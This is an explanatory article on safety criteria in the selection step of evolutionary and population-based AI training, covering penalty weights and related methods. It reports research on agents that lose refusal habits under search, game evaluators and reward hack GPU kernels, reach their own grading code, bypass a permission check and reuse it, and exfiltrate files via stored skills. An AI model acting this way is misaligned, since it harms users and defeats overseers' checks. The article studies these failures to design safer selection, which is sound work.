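# Safety criteria in the selection step of evolutionary and population-based AI training

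## How selection works in evolutionary and population-based training

Evolutionary and population-based training are methods for building AI systems by trial and selection. The developer keeps a population of candidates rather than improving a single model. The candidates may be neural networks, policies that control a robot or a game character, prompts, or computer programs. A test gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. The developer builds the next round from candidates that score well and discards the others. Developers use these methods to tune the training of neural networks, to train agents that play games, and more recently to let language models improve code.

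Selection keeps whatever raises the score. A developer who also cares how often a candidate behaves unsafely has to measure that behaviour and can use the measurement at several points in the process.

### The loop

*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes evolutionary computation as a repeated cycle of variation, evaluation and selection. Variation makes new candidates by altering an existing one (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover). Evaluation runs each new candidate on the task and records its fitness. Selection determines which candidates become parents. Offspring inherit most of their parents' traits, so gains accumulate from round to round.

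The simplest form of the cycle is a method called the evolution strategy. It starts with a list of numbers x, such as the weights of a small network. In each round, it draws λ random variants around x, scores them all, and moves x towards the best μ.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, needs more information than selection does. It computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The calculation works only if the error varies smoothly with the weights. Selection needs only a score for each candidate, and often only their ranking. For example, a rule that keeps the top fifth of a population makes the same choice after every score is doubled or increased by ten, because the ranking doesn't change.

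This makes selection convenient for safety tests, whose results are rarely smooth. A count of harmful answers to 1,000 prompts and a reviewer's opinion that one candidate behaved worse than another have no usable gradient of their own, but either can decide which candidates get copied. The distinction from gradient methods is not sharp, since natural evolution strategies, for example, use the scores of many variants to estimate a gradient. Selection requires many evaluations, and a score alone doesn't show how the candidate achieved it.

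### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) puts gradient descent inside the evolutionary loop. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues developed it at the AI laboratory DeepMind and described it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Training depends heavily on hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step. The best values change as training goes on, so PBT adjusts them during the run. For agents that learned to play games, the procedure went as follows.

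1. Between 10 and 80 candidates train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own weights and its own settings.
2. The algorithm scores each candidate by its average result over its last ten episodes of play.
3. At intervals of one to ten million game steps, the algorithm ranks the population. A candidate in the bottom 20% loses its weights and settings and receives a copy of those of a random candidate from the top 20%. Jaderberg and colleagues call this step "exploit".
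4. The algorithm then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and training resumes. This step is "explore".

Candidates do not have to wait for one another, so there are no strict generations. When training ends, the procedure returns the candidate with the highest fitness.

A toy problem from the same paper shows why the copying matters. The true objective is Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is greatest when both weights are zero. Gradient descent can use only a substitute, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are settings. Two candidates start at θ = (0.9, 0.9), one with settings (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Without copying, each candidate drives one weight to zero and never moves the other, so Q stops at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. Under PBT, the weaker candidate copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its direction. The pair reaches the optimum, and most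 of the improvement comes from the copying. Q guides the candidates even though it is used only to rank them, not to calculate gradients.

The same thing happened on real tasks. Gradient descent usually cannot optimise BLEU, a score for machine translation based on overlap with human translations. Jaderberg and colleagues ranked 32 translation models by BLEU and raised the test score to 22.65, from 22.30 for a baseline that engineers had carefully tuned. On a set of three-dimensional navigation and memory games, PBT averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search over settings with the same number of candidates.

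PBT copies weights as well as settings. Bai and colleagues therefore class it as Lamarckian, after the idea that offspring inherit what a parent acquired during its life. A copy starts with everything the winner has learned, including habits that the fitness score did not measure, and this inheritance can help or harm safety.

### Short-sighted ranking

PBT ranks candidates by their current performance, and Jaderberg and colleagues described it as "inherently greedy". For example, lowering the learning rate tends to bring an immediate gain, but keeping it high for longer tends to produce a better network in the end. Dalibard and Jaderberg, two of PBT's inventors, measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). PBT cut the learning rate almost from the start, and its schedules led to an average accuracy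 of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Ranking part of the population by speed of improvement instead of current accuracy raised the result to 76.5%.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in PBT on simulated robot tasks. It again compared PBT with random search, in which 32 candidates train with random settings and never copy one another. On a walking task called Walker2D, PBT led after 50 million steps, with 3,822 points against 3,309. After a billion steps, PBT had risen only to 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. PBT finished behind random search on four of the five tasks.

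Doulazmi and colleagues trace this to two kinds of collapse. Settings such as the learning rate shrink too early because shrinking them improves performance right away. The population also loses variety as it fills with close relatives of a few early winners. This loss of variety hurt performance on some tasks even when the experimenters held all settings fixed. As a remedy, they split the population into groups that select at different intervals, from every million steps to every 50 million, with some exchange between groups. That version scored 9,545 on Walker2D.

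None of these experiments measured safety, but the mechanism does not depend on what the score measures. If developers measure safety at the same short intervals, selection will favour candidates that look safe at that moment and may overwrite one that would have become safer with more training.

### Language models as the source of variation

In a newer form of the method, the candidates are programs and a language model modifies them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent as a task with an evaluator that can run code, a population or archive of programs, one or more language models that write new versions, and a procedure for choosing which programs feed the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a prominent example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and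 colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop. The language model receives some of the better programs and proposes edits. The evaluator, which is fixed code that the user normally writes, runs each new program and returns a number. The higher-scoring programs become parents.

The candidates can also be agents, meaning language models together with the code that lets them use tools and carry out tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses a version of the short-sightedness problem. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search by a measure of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants).

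Mutation in a classical evolutionary algorithm is random, but a language model that generates variants can use the parent program, advice from a human expert and usually the earlier scores. The evaluation therefore influences which variants are generated, as well as which are selected. Using a language model also makes the evaluator the main thing the human contributes. For the commercial version of AlphaEvolve, Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* makes customers responsible for designing and building the evaluator.

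Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 search runs of 100 steps each, on mathematical problems and programming contests. The line of parents from the starting program to the best one was typically only four to six programs long, and most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to it. A few selection decisions therefore determine what the final program inherits.

### The problem in symbols

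Let x be a candidate, f(x) its performance on the task and g(x) the true rate at which it behaves unsafely in use. Let c be the highest rate the developer will accept. The developer wants to

maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c.

A candidate that meets the condition is feasible. Mathematicians have studied problems of this shape for a long time, and if g were known the difficulty would lie only in the search. But nobody can observe g. A test yields an estimate ĝ(x), for instance the share of n test cases in which the candidate did something forbidden. The estimate differs from the truth in two ways:

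ĝ(x) = g(x) + b(x) + ε(x).

The term ε is chance error. If the cases are independent, its typical size is √(g(1 − g)/n), so for a candidate with a true rate of 2% it is about 1 percentage point with 200 test cases and 0.44 points with 1,000. The term b is the systematic gap between behaviour on the test and behaviour in use, and adding more cases of the same kind does not reduce it. The score for f also has both kinds of error.

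Some of the mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive at every point, but their evaluator could check only a discrete version of it. The search sometimes exploited this gap and returned constructions that passed the check but did not solve the problem.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, quotes Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the notation above, selection favours a low ĝ whether it comes from a small g or a large negative error.

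How much a measure degrades varies considerably in practice. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had evolved against the public tests of programming contests and rescored them on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, programs from ShinkaEvolve improved on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones, while those from OpenEvolve gained 1,606. The sample was small, at 30 pairs of runs and problems. In the original PBT experiments, the gain carried over to a measure that was not used for selection. Jaderberg and colleagues selected image generators by a quality score from one classifier and reported the score from another, to avoid overfitting the reported number. PBT raised the selection score from 6.39 to 6.80 and the reported score from 6.45 to 6.89.

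### Where a safety measure can enter

The most direct place to include safety is the score. The developer can fold ĝ into the fitness, so that unsafe behaviour lowers a candidate's rank, or can keep performance and safety as two separate numbers, as multi-objective versions of PBT do. Depending on how the selection rule combines the two, a candidate with a poor safety result may still survive if it performs well enough.

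A filter removes candidates before the ranking. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a separate language model can grade a property that is hard to express in code. The user can either add this grade to the scores or discard programs that fall short. The paper's example of such a property is simplicity, not safety. Users can also arrange tests in order of difficulty, so that only programs with good enough results at one stage go on to the next. A developer could put a safety test that needs little compute early in that sequence and one that needs more compute late.

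Some systems keep an archive of earlier candidates that can become parents of new ones, so the rule for entering the archive matters as well as the rule for choosing parents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) admits an agent only if its code compiles and it can still edit code, and gives every archived agent some chance of becoming a parent. An unsafe agent that enters at round 3 can therefore still have offspring at round 70, even if it has ranked poorly ever since. A safety condition on entry would prevent this, but would also lose whatever else the agent might have passed on.

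Finally, after the search ends, the developer picks one candidate to use. PBT by default takes the one with the highest fitness, but the developer can choose by a different score from the one that drove the search. A safety test used only at this point has had no influence on the population, so it hasn't made the candidates safer and may reject all of them. The advantage is that the population hasn't spent hundreds of rounds adapting to the test. A test in the score, the filter or the archive acts in every round, so it can shape the candidates much more, but errors in ĝ also have many more chances to be selected.

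### A population of six

The rules for using a safety measure are easiest to compare on one small population. The figures below are invented. The permitted violation rate, c, is 2%. The task score is measured performance, and the last column is ĝ, the violation rate observed on a test, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

| Candidate | Task score | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9% |
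| B | 84 | 4% |
| C | 80 | 2.5% |
| D | 76 | 1.5% |
| E | 70 | 0.5% |
| F | 60 | 0.5% |

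## What happens to safety when selection ignores it

Suppose a developer ranks the six candidates A to F by task score alone and keeps the top three. A, B and C survive, with an average measured violation rate of 5.2%, compared with 3% for the whole population. Although the developer never asked for unsafe behaviour, selecting for task score also selects for violations because the high-scoring candidates in this population violate more.

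Real populations can differ from this. In some experiments, safety fell while a search improved task performance, but in at least one, a kind of misbehaviour that selection did not measure became rarer.

### How selection loses a safeguard

A safeguard is anything in a candidate that makes unsafe behaviour rarer, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests or a line of code that requires confirmation before deleting a file. Whether it survives selection depends on how it affects the candidate's score.

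Many safeguards lower an agent's score. An agent that waits for confirmation finishes fewer tasks in the time allowed, and an agent that refuses a borderline request earns no points for that request. If two candidates are otherwise equal, the one without the safeguard ranks higher and gets copied. Over many rounds the safeguard disappears, and it disappears faster the more it lowers the score and the more faithfully offspring inherit the difference.

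If a safeguard has no effect on the score, selection neither favors nor disfavors it, so it drifts at random. If the six violation rates were shuffled at random among the six task scores, the top three candidates would average 3% over many shuffles, the same as the population, but their average in a single shuffle could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.2%. Chance matters most when few candidates become parents, as in the short winning lines of descent that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded.

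In the long run, drift tends to break safeguards that selection doesn't test. An edit that breaks one doesn't lower the score, so selection doesn't remove it, and careless edits break working code more often than they fix broken code. Safeguards can also disappear because selection copies whole candidates. If a rewrite raises the score and happens to delete a check, every descendant inherits the deletion.

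Selection can also spread a safeguard that nobody measures, if the safeguard raises the score. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) say that selecting for usefulness could reduce safety, but that the two need not conflict. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do in a given case.

### Misevolution

The best-known measurements come from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied self-evolving agents, which change themselves in response to the results of their own work. They call it "misevolution" when such changes go wrong without anyone intending it. They looked at changes to the workflow, the memory, the tools and the model's weights.

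The workflow experiment is the closest to selection by task score. AFlow is a search program that looks for better ways to arrange calls to a language model. Shao and colleagues started it from a single-step workflow, in which the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct simply answers, and ran it for 20 iterations on programming exercises from the HumanEval benchmark. Safety played no part in the search, and they kept the workflow that performed best. They then tested both the original and the selected workflow on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful code.

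The memory experiment used the same safety test. A coding agent called SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on real software repairs for three rounds and extracted strategies from its attempts. The experimenters then gave the model those strategies while it handled the harmful requests. In both experiments, they also tried adding an instruction to the prompt as a simple fix.

| Result on RedCode-Gen | Before | After evolution | After the added instruction |
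|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow search: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow search: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The winning workflow looked harmless: it asked the model for three independent answers, and a last step chose among them. This is a sensible way to gain accuracy on programming exercises, but on harmful requests the last step tended to pick the more detailed answer. In one case it rejected a program that only printed messages to simulate an attack and picked one that actually communicated with an attacker's server.

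HumanEval contains no harmful requests, so refusing them could not affect the score. A change that improved performance on the exercises removed the refusal habit as a side effect. This evidence comes from one optimised workflow built on one model, with safety measured at the start and the end. It shows that the effect can be large, but not how often this kind of search will produce it.

The other pathways involve less selection. For the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they had created. One family, Absolute-Zero, alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model they tested became less safe after self-training. When they repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly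 harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Each model trained alone, without competing against other candidates, so the result is relevant to selection mainly through PBT, where every candidate trains this way between rounds of copying.

A second memory experiment is closer to selection by fitness because it includes feedback on past actions. The experimenters tested seven models on 40 cases they had written in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained records of past customer interactions, the feedback each had received, and a new query. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models took an action that had earned good feedback in the past but harmed the user or the business. Without the records, none of them did. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, safety held steady until round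 60 and then collapsed, so a safety test at round 50 would have missed the problem. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

The tool experiments found high rates of unsafe behaviour but could not show a decline in safety, because they had no earlier state to compare with. Eight models created a tool for one task and reused it for a second that called for more care. On average, they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of 25 cases. When six models processed outside software with hidden malicious code, the best refusal rate was only 7.28%. An explicit instruction to assess safety first raised it to 69.0%. These agents had never had the safeguard, so selection can't have removed it.

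### Unsafe skills that outlive their origin

Several 2026 studies examine what happens to an unsafe habit after an agent stores it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) studies agents that save procedures from past tasks as written "skills" and look them up later. In one illustration, a user asks for a small script that sends local settings files, which may contain passwords, to a team address, and asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent follows its saved skill and sends the files to that outside address.

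Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated blocks of malicious tasks with blocks of related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Between tasks they erased everything but the skill library, so any change in behaviour could only come from the library. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and several published methods for updating skills, all with the same underlying model.

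All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into the new session. Updating skills increased the completion of harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on the malicious tasks in 17. A developer who compared the methods only by usefulness would miss the increase in harm.

Nine of the 21 tasks in every sequence were malicious by design. The study therefore measures how well agents preserve an unsafe procedure that someone else has supplied, and gives little evidence about how often one arises by itself. For that, Chen and colleagues cite other work from 2026, in which experience from harmless tasks alone made web-browsing and embodied agents less safe.

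As a remedy, Mao and colleagues made safety part of the decision about which skills to keep. A critic model scores each new skill for risk, and a second component can delete or narrow unsafe steps but cannot add anything. When the library is full, the skill with the lowest usefulness minus risk is removed first. On one of the agents, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, while the completion of harmless tasks during learning stayed within 0.4 percentage points. The agent became less useful in the new session because some of the deleted steps were necessary. A variant that replays harmless tasks before accepting a repair still cut harm by 16 points and kept usefulness in that session within 1.3 points of the untreated agent. In this setting, then, the skills' usefulness did not depend on most of their unsafe content.

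### Safe agents, unsafe populations

A stronger claim in this literature is that a population of individually safe agents can evolve towards unsafe behaviour. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn of a related danger, in which a single compromised agent passes harmful knowledge to the others through shared memory. They also describe a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the agent's library permanently.

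Lin and colleagues tested something narrower than these arguments claim. They planted 40 attacks in Hermes, an open-source agent that rewrites its own skills and memory. All 40 persisted, and the agent's security scanner blocked one. This is strong evidence that an unsafe change can survive in a self-evolving agent after an attacker plants it, but the experiment didn't test whether a population of safe agents becomes unsafe.

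The claim holds in theory under stated conditions. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives a mathematical model in which each agent's rate of forbidden copying stays fixed while the population's average rises past its limit, because the riskier variant reproduces faster. This requires agents with the unsafe trait to leave more descendants, the same condition that decided the outcome for candidates A, B and C. How often real AI populations meet that condition is an empirical question.

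Two other works make similar arguments but don't measure the effect. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once. The other saves it as a skill, earns high task scores with it and reuses it, and a model later trained on that agent's work may inherit the shortcut. Gong and colleagues caution that finding the same failure in several descendants doesn't prove they inherited it, since a common cause may have produced it in each of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the idea beyond the laboratory. Developers, customers and regulators influence which models people use, copy or ban, and these choices also favour some dispositions over others.

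Experiments have shown that single agents can lose safeguards as they adapt, and that unsafe material can persist once an agent has stored it. So far, only modelling and reasoning support the claim that unsafe behaviour can spread through a population of individually safe agents.

### AIDE²: a search that reduced reward hacking

The most interesting evidence in the other direction comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Weco AI. It describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps the rewrites that work best. AIDE² leaves the agent's language model unchanged and evolves the software around it, which selects the next solution to work on, the contents of the prompt and the result to submit.

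The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It repeatedly edits the code and sees the resulting score, then submits one solution. The tasks come from machine-learning engineering, competition-style optimisation problems and the design of software for other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent with their grades and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it replaces that version.

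To compute the grade, the system rescores each submitted solution on private data and averages the results over all tasks. It doesn't use the scores that the research agent saw while working. The agent under revision never sees the private scores, but the outer agent sees the grades.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The loop accepted seven, the last at step 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting, which the selection tasks did not cover.

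Srikanth and colleagues then asked whether selecting for high scores had made the agents more inclined to cheat. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a separate study of agents that optimise code over many steps, gives reason to worry, since it describes reward hacking as a central failure mode of such systems.

The test used GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agent had to make a kernel faster, and the score it saw was the kernel's speed when run alone on a fixed test input. The experimenters then inserted each kernel into the training of a real network and measured how much of the speedup remained. They did this for 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, with three runs of each. A combination counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original when run alone, but lost more than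 half of that speedup in training or crashed there.

| Agent | Combinations with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Best agent at step 47 | 39% |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 32% |
| Agent built by Weco's engineers | 39% |

Kernels were not among the selection tasks, and no part of the grade counted hacking. The behaviour improved anyway.

A likely explanation is that hacking affected the grade to some extent. An agent that raises its visible score with tricks that don't carry over to the private data will submit solutions that do badly there, which lowers its grade. Across three runs of the search, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that had received a grade beat the best agent on the visible scores but failed on the private ones. Hacking on the kernel test similarly creates a gap between visible and real gains. If so, restraint helped an agent's grade because the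 selection scores were hidden. Testing this would require running the search again with selection on the visible scores and comparing the hacking rates.

The final agent's code contains several additions that might have helped. One reminds the model, in every prompt for writing code, that a hidden test will score the solution and that robust approaches are preferable. Another asks the model again when it returns almost no code. A third penalises solutions whose scores lie far from the median of the leading group, to avoid choosing one that scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the third addition over the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. It survived selection because it belonged to an agent that scored well. Reading an evolved agent's code is therefore a poor way to judge how safe the agent is, since a rule that looks like a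 safeguard may have no effect.

The remaining change, which attracts the most comment, is a small patch in the final agent that deals with a bug in one task's private scoring script. If a single test case failed, the script crashed on all of them, and the patch confines the failure to that case. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the system repaired the broken evaluation and did not exploit it. That is true and welcome, but it is weak evidence of good character, because rescuing the other test cases' results should also raise the agent's grade, so selection for the grade alone would favour the repair. The patch also shows that the search could reach part of the code that graded it, and a patch written to inflate the scores could have raised the grade as well.

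The fall in hacking also calls for some caution. With 38 combinations, the rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases of hacking. Even if the combinations were independent, the standard error on each rate would be about 8 percentage points. The drop from the first agent to the last is probably real, but the final agent had only three fewer cases than the engineers' agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The definition of hacking also excludes kernels with no speedup in isolation, so an agent that found fewer speedups would appear to hack less.

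More important, Srikanth and colleagues measured hacking along a single lineage. The hacking figures don't cover two further runs of the search, which accepted two and four rewrites. They also didn't identify which rewrites caused the decline. One lineage is enough to refute the idea that selection for performance always increases cheating, but not to estimate how often the decline would happen again.

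AFlow and AIDE² both searched for better software around an unchanged model. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed under AFlow, which was guided by exercises that gave no credit for refusing. The private scores that guided AIDE² gave some credit for gains that carry over, and hacking declined. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion, but both results are consistent with the idea that what the score rewards also affects properties it doesn't measure.

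### Merging models with and without safety data

Model merging allows a more direct comparison, because the developer can add safety to the objective without changing the rest of the method. Merging combines the weights of several models that share an architecture, for instance as a weighted average, to get one model with the skills of all of them. In the evolutionary version, each candidate is a recipe for combining the models, and selection keeps the recipes whose merged models do best on a chosen set of examples.

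If the examples used to guide a model merge contain only mathematics or chemistry questions, a merging recipe isn't penalised for weakening a well-behaved parent model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that the merging methods then in use passed on the parents' unsafe behaviour along with their expertise. They generated examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals and added them to the data that guided the merge. The resulting models kept the expertise and refused harmful requests more reliably.

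That work studies models from before 2025 and involves far less search than AIDE². It is useful because it compares different objectives while keeping the merging method the same. Gong and colleagues still list merging as one way unsafe behaviour can pass from one model to another. They draw the same practical lesson for self-improving systems in general, that a security check inside the selection step can stop an unsafe shortcut before later versions inherit it.

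## Subtracting a penalty for unsafe behaviour

An evolutionary search maximises a score, so the obvious way to impose a limit is to take points off candidates that exceed it. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, traces the idea to the mathematician Richard Courant in the 1940s and describes it as the field's most common way of handling constraints. If c is the permitted rate, a candidate's constraint violation is v(x) = max(0, ĝ(x) − c), and its penalised score is

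F(x) = f(x) − w · v(x).

The penalty weight w sets how many points of task score offset one percentage point of violation. Candidates within the limit lose no points, so the penalty gives E, with a measured rate of 0.5%, no advantage over D, with 1.5%.

### The penalty on the six candidates

If the limit is 2%, A exceeds it by 7 percentage points, B by 2 and C by 0.5. D, E and F are feasible. The penalised scores at several weights are as follows.

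| w | A | B | C | D | E | F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 76 | 70 | 60 | A |
| 1 | 83 | 82 | 79.5 | 76 | 70 | 60 | A |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 79 | 76 | 70 | 60 | B |
| 5 | 55 | 74 | 77.5 | 76 | 70 | 60 | C |
| 10 | 20 | 64 | 75 | 76 | 70 | 60 | D |

C scores 4 points more than D on the task and exceeds the limit by 0.5, so D overtakes C when w passes 4/0.5 = 8. The winner respects the limit only above that weight. At w = 5, the penalty has already changed the winner twice, but the winning candidate still exceeds the limit. Google's documentation for AlphaEvolve similarly warns users that the search may ignore weak penalties.

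Selection usually keeps several parents, so it needs a larger weight. If the developer keeps the top three at w = 10, they are D, C and E, so C still has offspring. C leaves the top three only when w passes 40 and F also outranks it.

*Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) defines the critical penalty coefficient of two neighbours in a ranking as the penalty weight at which they change places. For these six candidates the lowest such value is 1.2, where B overtakes A. Any smaller weight has no effect on the ranking. Above 40, every feasible candidate outranks every infeasible one, and increasing the weight further has no effect. The useful range therefore depends on which candidates are in the population and can change every round.

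### Rejecting every violator

The crudest variant is the "death penalty", which discards any candidate over the limit or gives it a fitness of zero. In this example, it would leave D, E and F. It needs only the limit and a pass/fail test, with no penalty weight to set.

The rule needs some feasible candidates to start with. If the whole first generation fails, every candidate has the same fitness and selection can't favour any of them. The rule also discards information, since it treats C, which is nearly good enough, the same as A. Coello Coello considers it suitable only when the feasible region is convex (roughly, in one piece without dents) and fills a fairly large part of the search space. He cites a comparison on a tightly constrained engineering problem in which an adaptive penalty found better solutions.

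Rejection can end a good lineage because of chance errors in a single safety test. Suppose each test has 200 independent cases and a candidate passes with four failures or fewer. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1.5% would fail the test about 18% of the time, and one with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass about 44% of the time.

### A fixed weight

With a fixed penalty, candidates that narrowly fail a safety criterion can still be selected, but the developer has to decide before the search begins how much better performance must be to offset unsafe behaviour. The developer has more of these choices to make when there are several kinds of unsafe behaviour. Coello Coello describes one scheme that sets separate weights for different levels of violation and needs 30 parameters for six constraints with two levels each.

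In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023), Hu, Pei and colleagues tried eight fixed penalty weights, from 0.00001 to 100, on five simulated robot tasks with a limit on average motor torque. Weights of 0.1 or less usually gave high rewards and large violations. Weights of 1 or more usually reduced the violations but produced robots that walked badly. No single weight suited all five tasks.

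Another problem in the same experiments was that, at the larger penalty weights, violations on some tasks fell early in training and then rose again. The method combined a population of controllers that evolved by selection with a separate learner that trained by gradient descent on the population's experience. The penalty applied to the learner, while selection used reward alone. Hu and colleagues explain that most of the training data came from controllers selected for reward, which pulled the learner back towards breaking the limit. PBT could have a similar problem if a developer put a safety penalty into every candidate's training loss but ranked the candidates by task score. The copying step would then favour the candidates that the penalty had affected least.

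What the weight multiplies also matters. In deep learning, developers often penalise the whole unsafe quantity, w · ĝ(x), instead of the excess over a limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this practice when a requirement is non-negotiable. They give an example in which no weight works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit, say 0.5. The right answer is π/6, but minimising cos x + w sin x gives π/2 for every w below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every w above 1, which is stricter than necessary.

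Their critique expressly excludes penalties on the violation itself. Among the six candidates, a penalty on the whole rate selects D only for weights between 4 and 6. Above 6 it selects E, which gives up six points of performance that the limit did not require. A penalty on only the excess selects D at every weight above 8, so it is easier to get right. But it does not favour candidates well below the limit, which a developer might want if the test understates the true rate.

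Another of their objections, which applies to both forms, is that lowering w looks like routine tuning, whereas raising the permitted rate is a visible decision that someone can question. In this population, C wins if w is lowered from 10 to 5 or if the permitted rate is raised from 2% to 2.5%.

### Gains that the search has not found yet

For the winner to be feasible, w has to exceed

(f(x) − f(best feasible)) / v(x)

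for every infeasible candidate x in the population. The top line of this fraction is the task score that a candidate gains by breaking the limit, and the developer cannot know in advance how large it will become.

Suppose the developer sets w = 10 after looking at the six candidates, and 50 rounds later the search produces a seventh, G, with a task score of 100 and a measured violation rate of 3.5%. G loses 15 points to the penalty and scores 85, which beats D's 76. For D to stay ahead, the weight would now have to be above 16, even though the safety rule has not changed. The search is designed to find ways to raise the score, and it found a shortcut that adds more points than the penalty removes.

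If the task score has a ceiling, the developer can calculate a weight that is always large enough. With scores capped at 100, a best feasible score of 76 and a smallest measurable violation of 0.5 points (one case in 200), any weight above 48 is enough. Many task scores have no ceiling, such as a program's speed or a trading agent's profit.

A very large penalty weight can make the best solution harder to find. Coello Coello points out that in many problems the best solution lies on the boundary of the feasible region. A heavy penalty drives the population quickly into the interior and makes it hard to return to the boundary. If the feasible region consists of several separate parts, the population may also settle in the first one it reaches. Infeasible candidates can act as "bridges" between the parts, in Runarsson and Yao's term. C might be one edit away from a version that scores 79 and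 violates the limit in only 1% of cases, and a search that discards C would have to find that version another way. The usual advice, known as the minimum penalty rule, is to keep the penalty just above the level at which infeasible solutions would win, which requires knowing that level.

This argument comes from mathematical problems, where a feasible solution is unaffected by any infeasible solutions it came from. A model descended from C also inherits C's untested behaviours, so searching through unsafe candidates is riskier in AI training than on a mathematical benchmark. A developer therefore has some reason to accept the lower performance that comes with a larger penalty.

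### Weights that change during the search

Dynamic penalties start low, so that the population can explore, and increase from round to round. In a well-known version by Joines and Houck, the weight in round t is (0.5t)^α, with α equal to 1 or 2. For the six candidates, the weight would first exceed 8 in round 17 with α = 1 and in round 6 with α = 2. The developer therefore has to know roughly how long the search will take. Coello Coello reports that results were very sensitive to the constants in the formula. In other researchers' tests, the method usually converged too early, either on an infeasible solution or on a feasible one far from the best.

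Much of the trouble comes from the early rounds, when the weight is low and selection favours candidates like A. Runarsson and Yao expect a rising schedule to work when the best solution with the limit is close to the best one without it, and to fail when they are far apart, because the population spends its first rounds moving in the wrong direction. In PBT, where a few early winners can quickly take over, D's lineage might be gone before the penalty is large enough to protect it.

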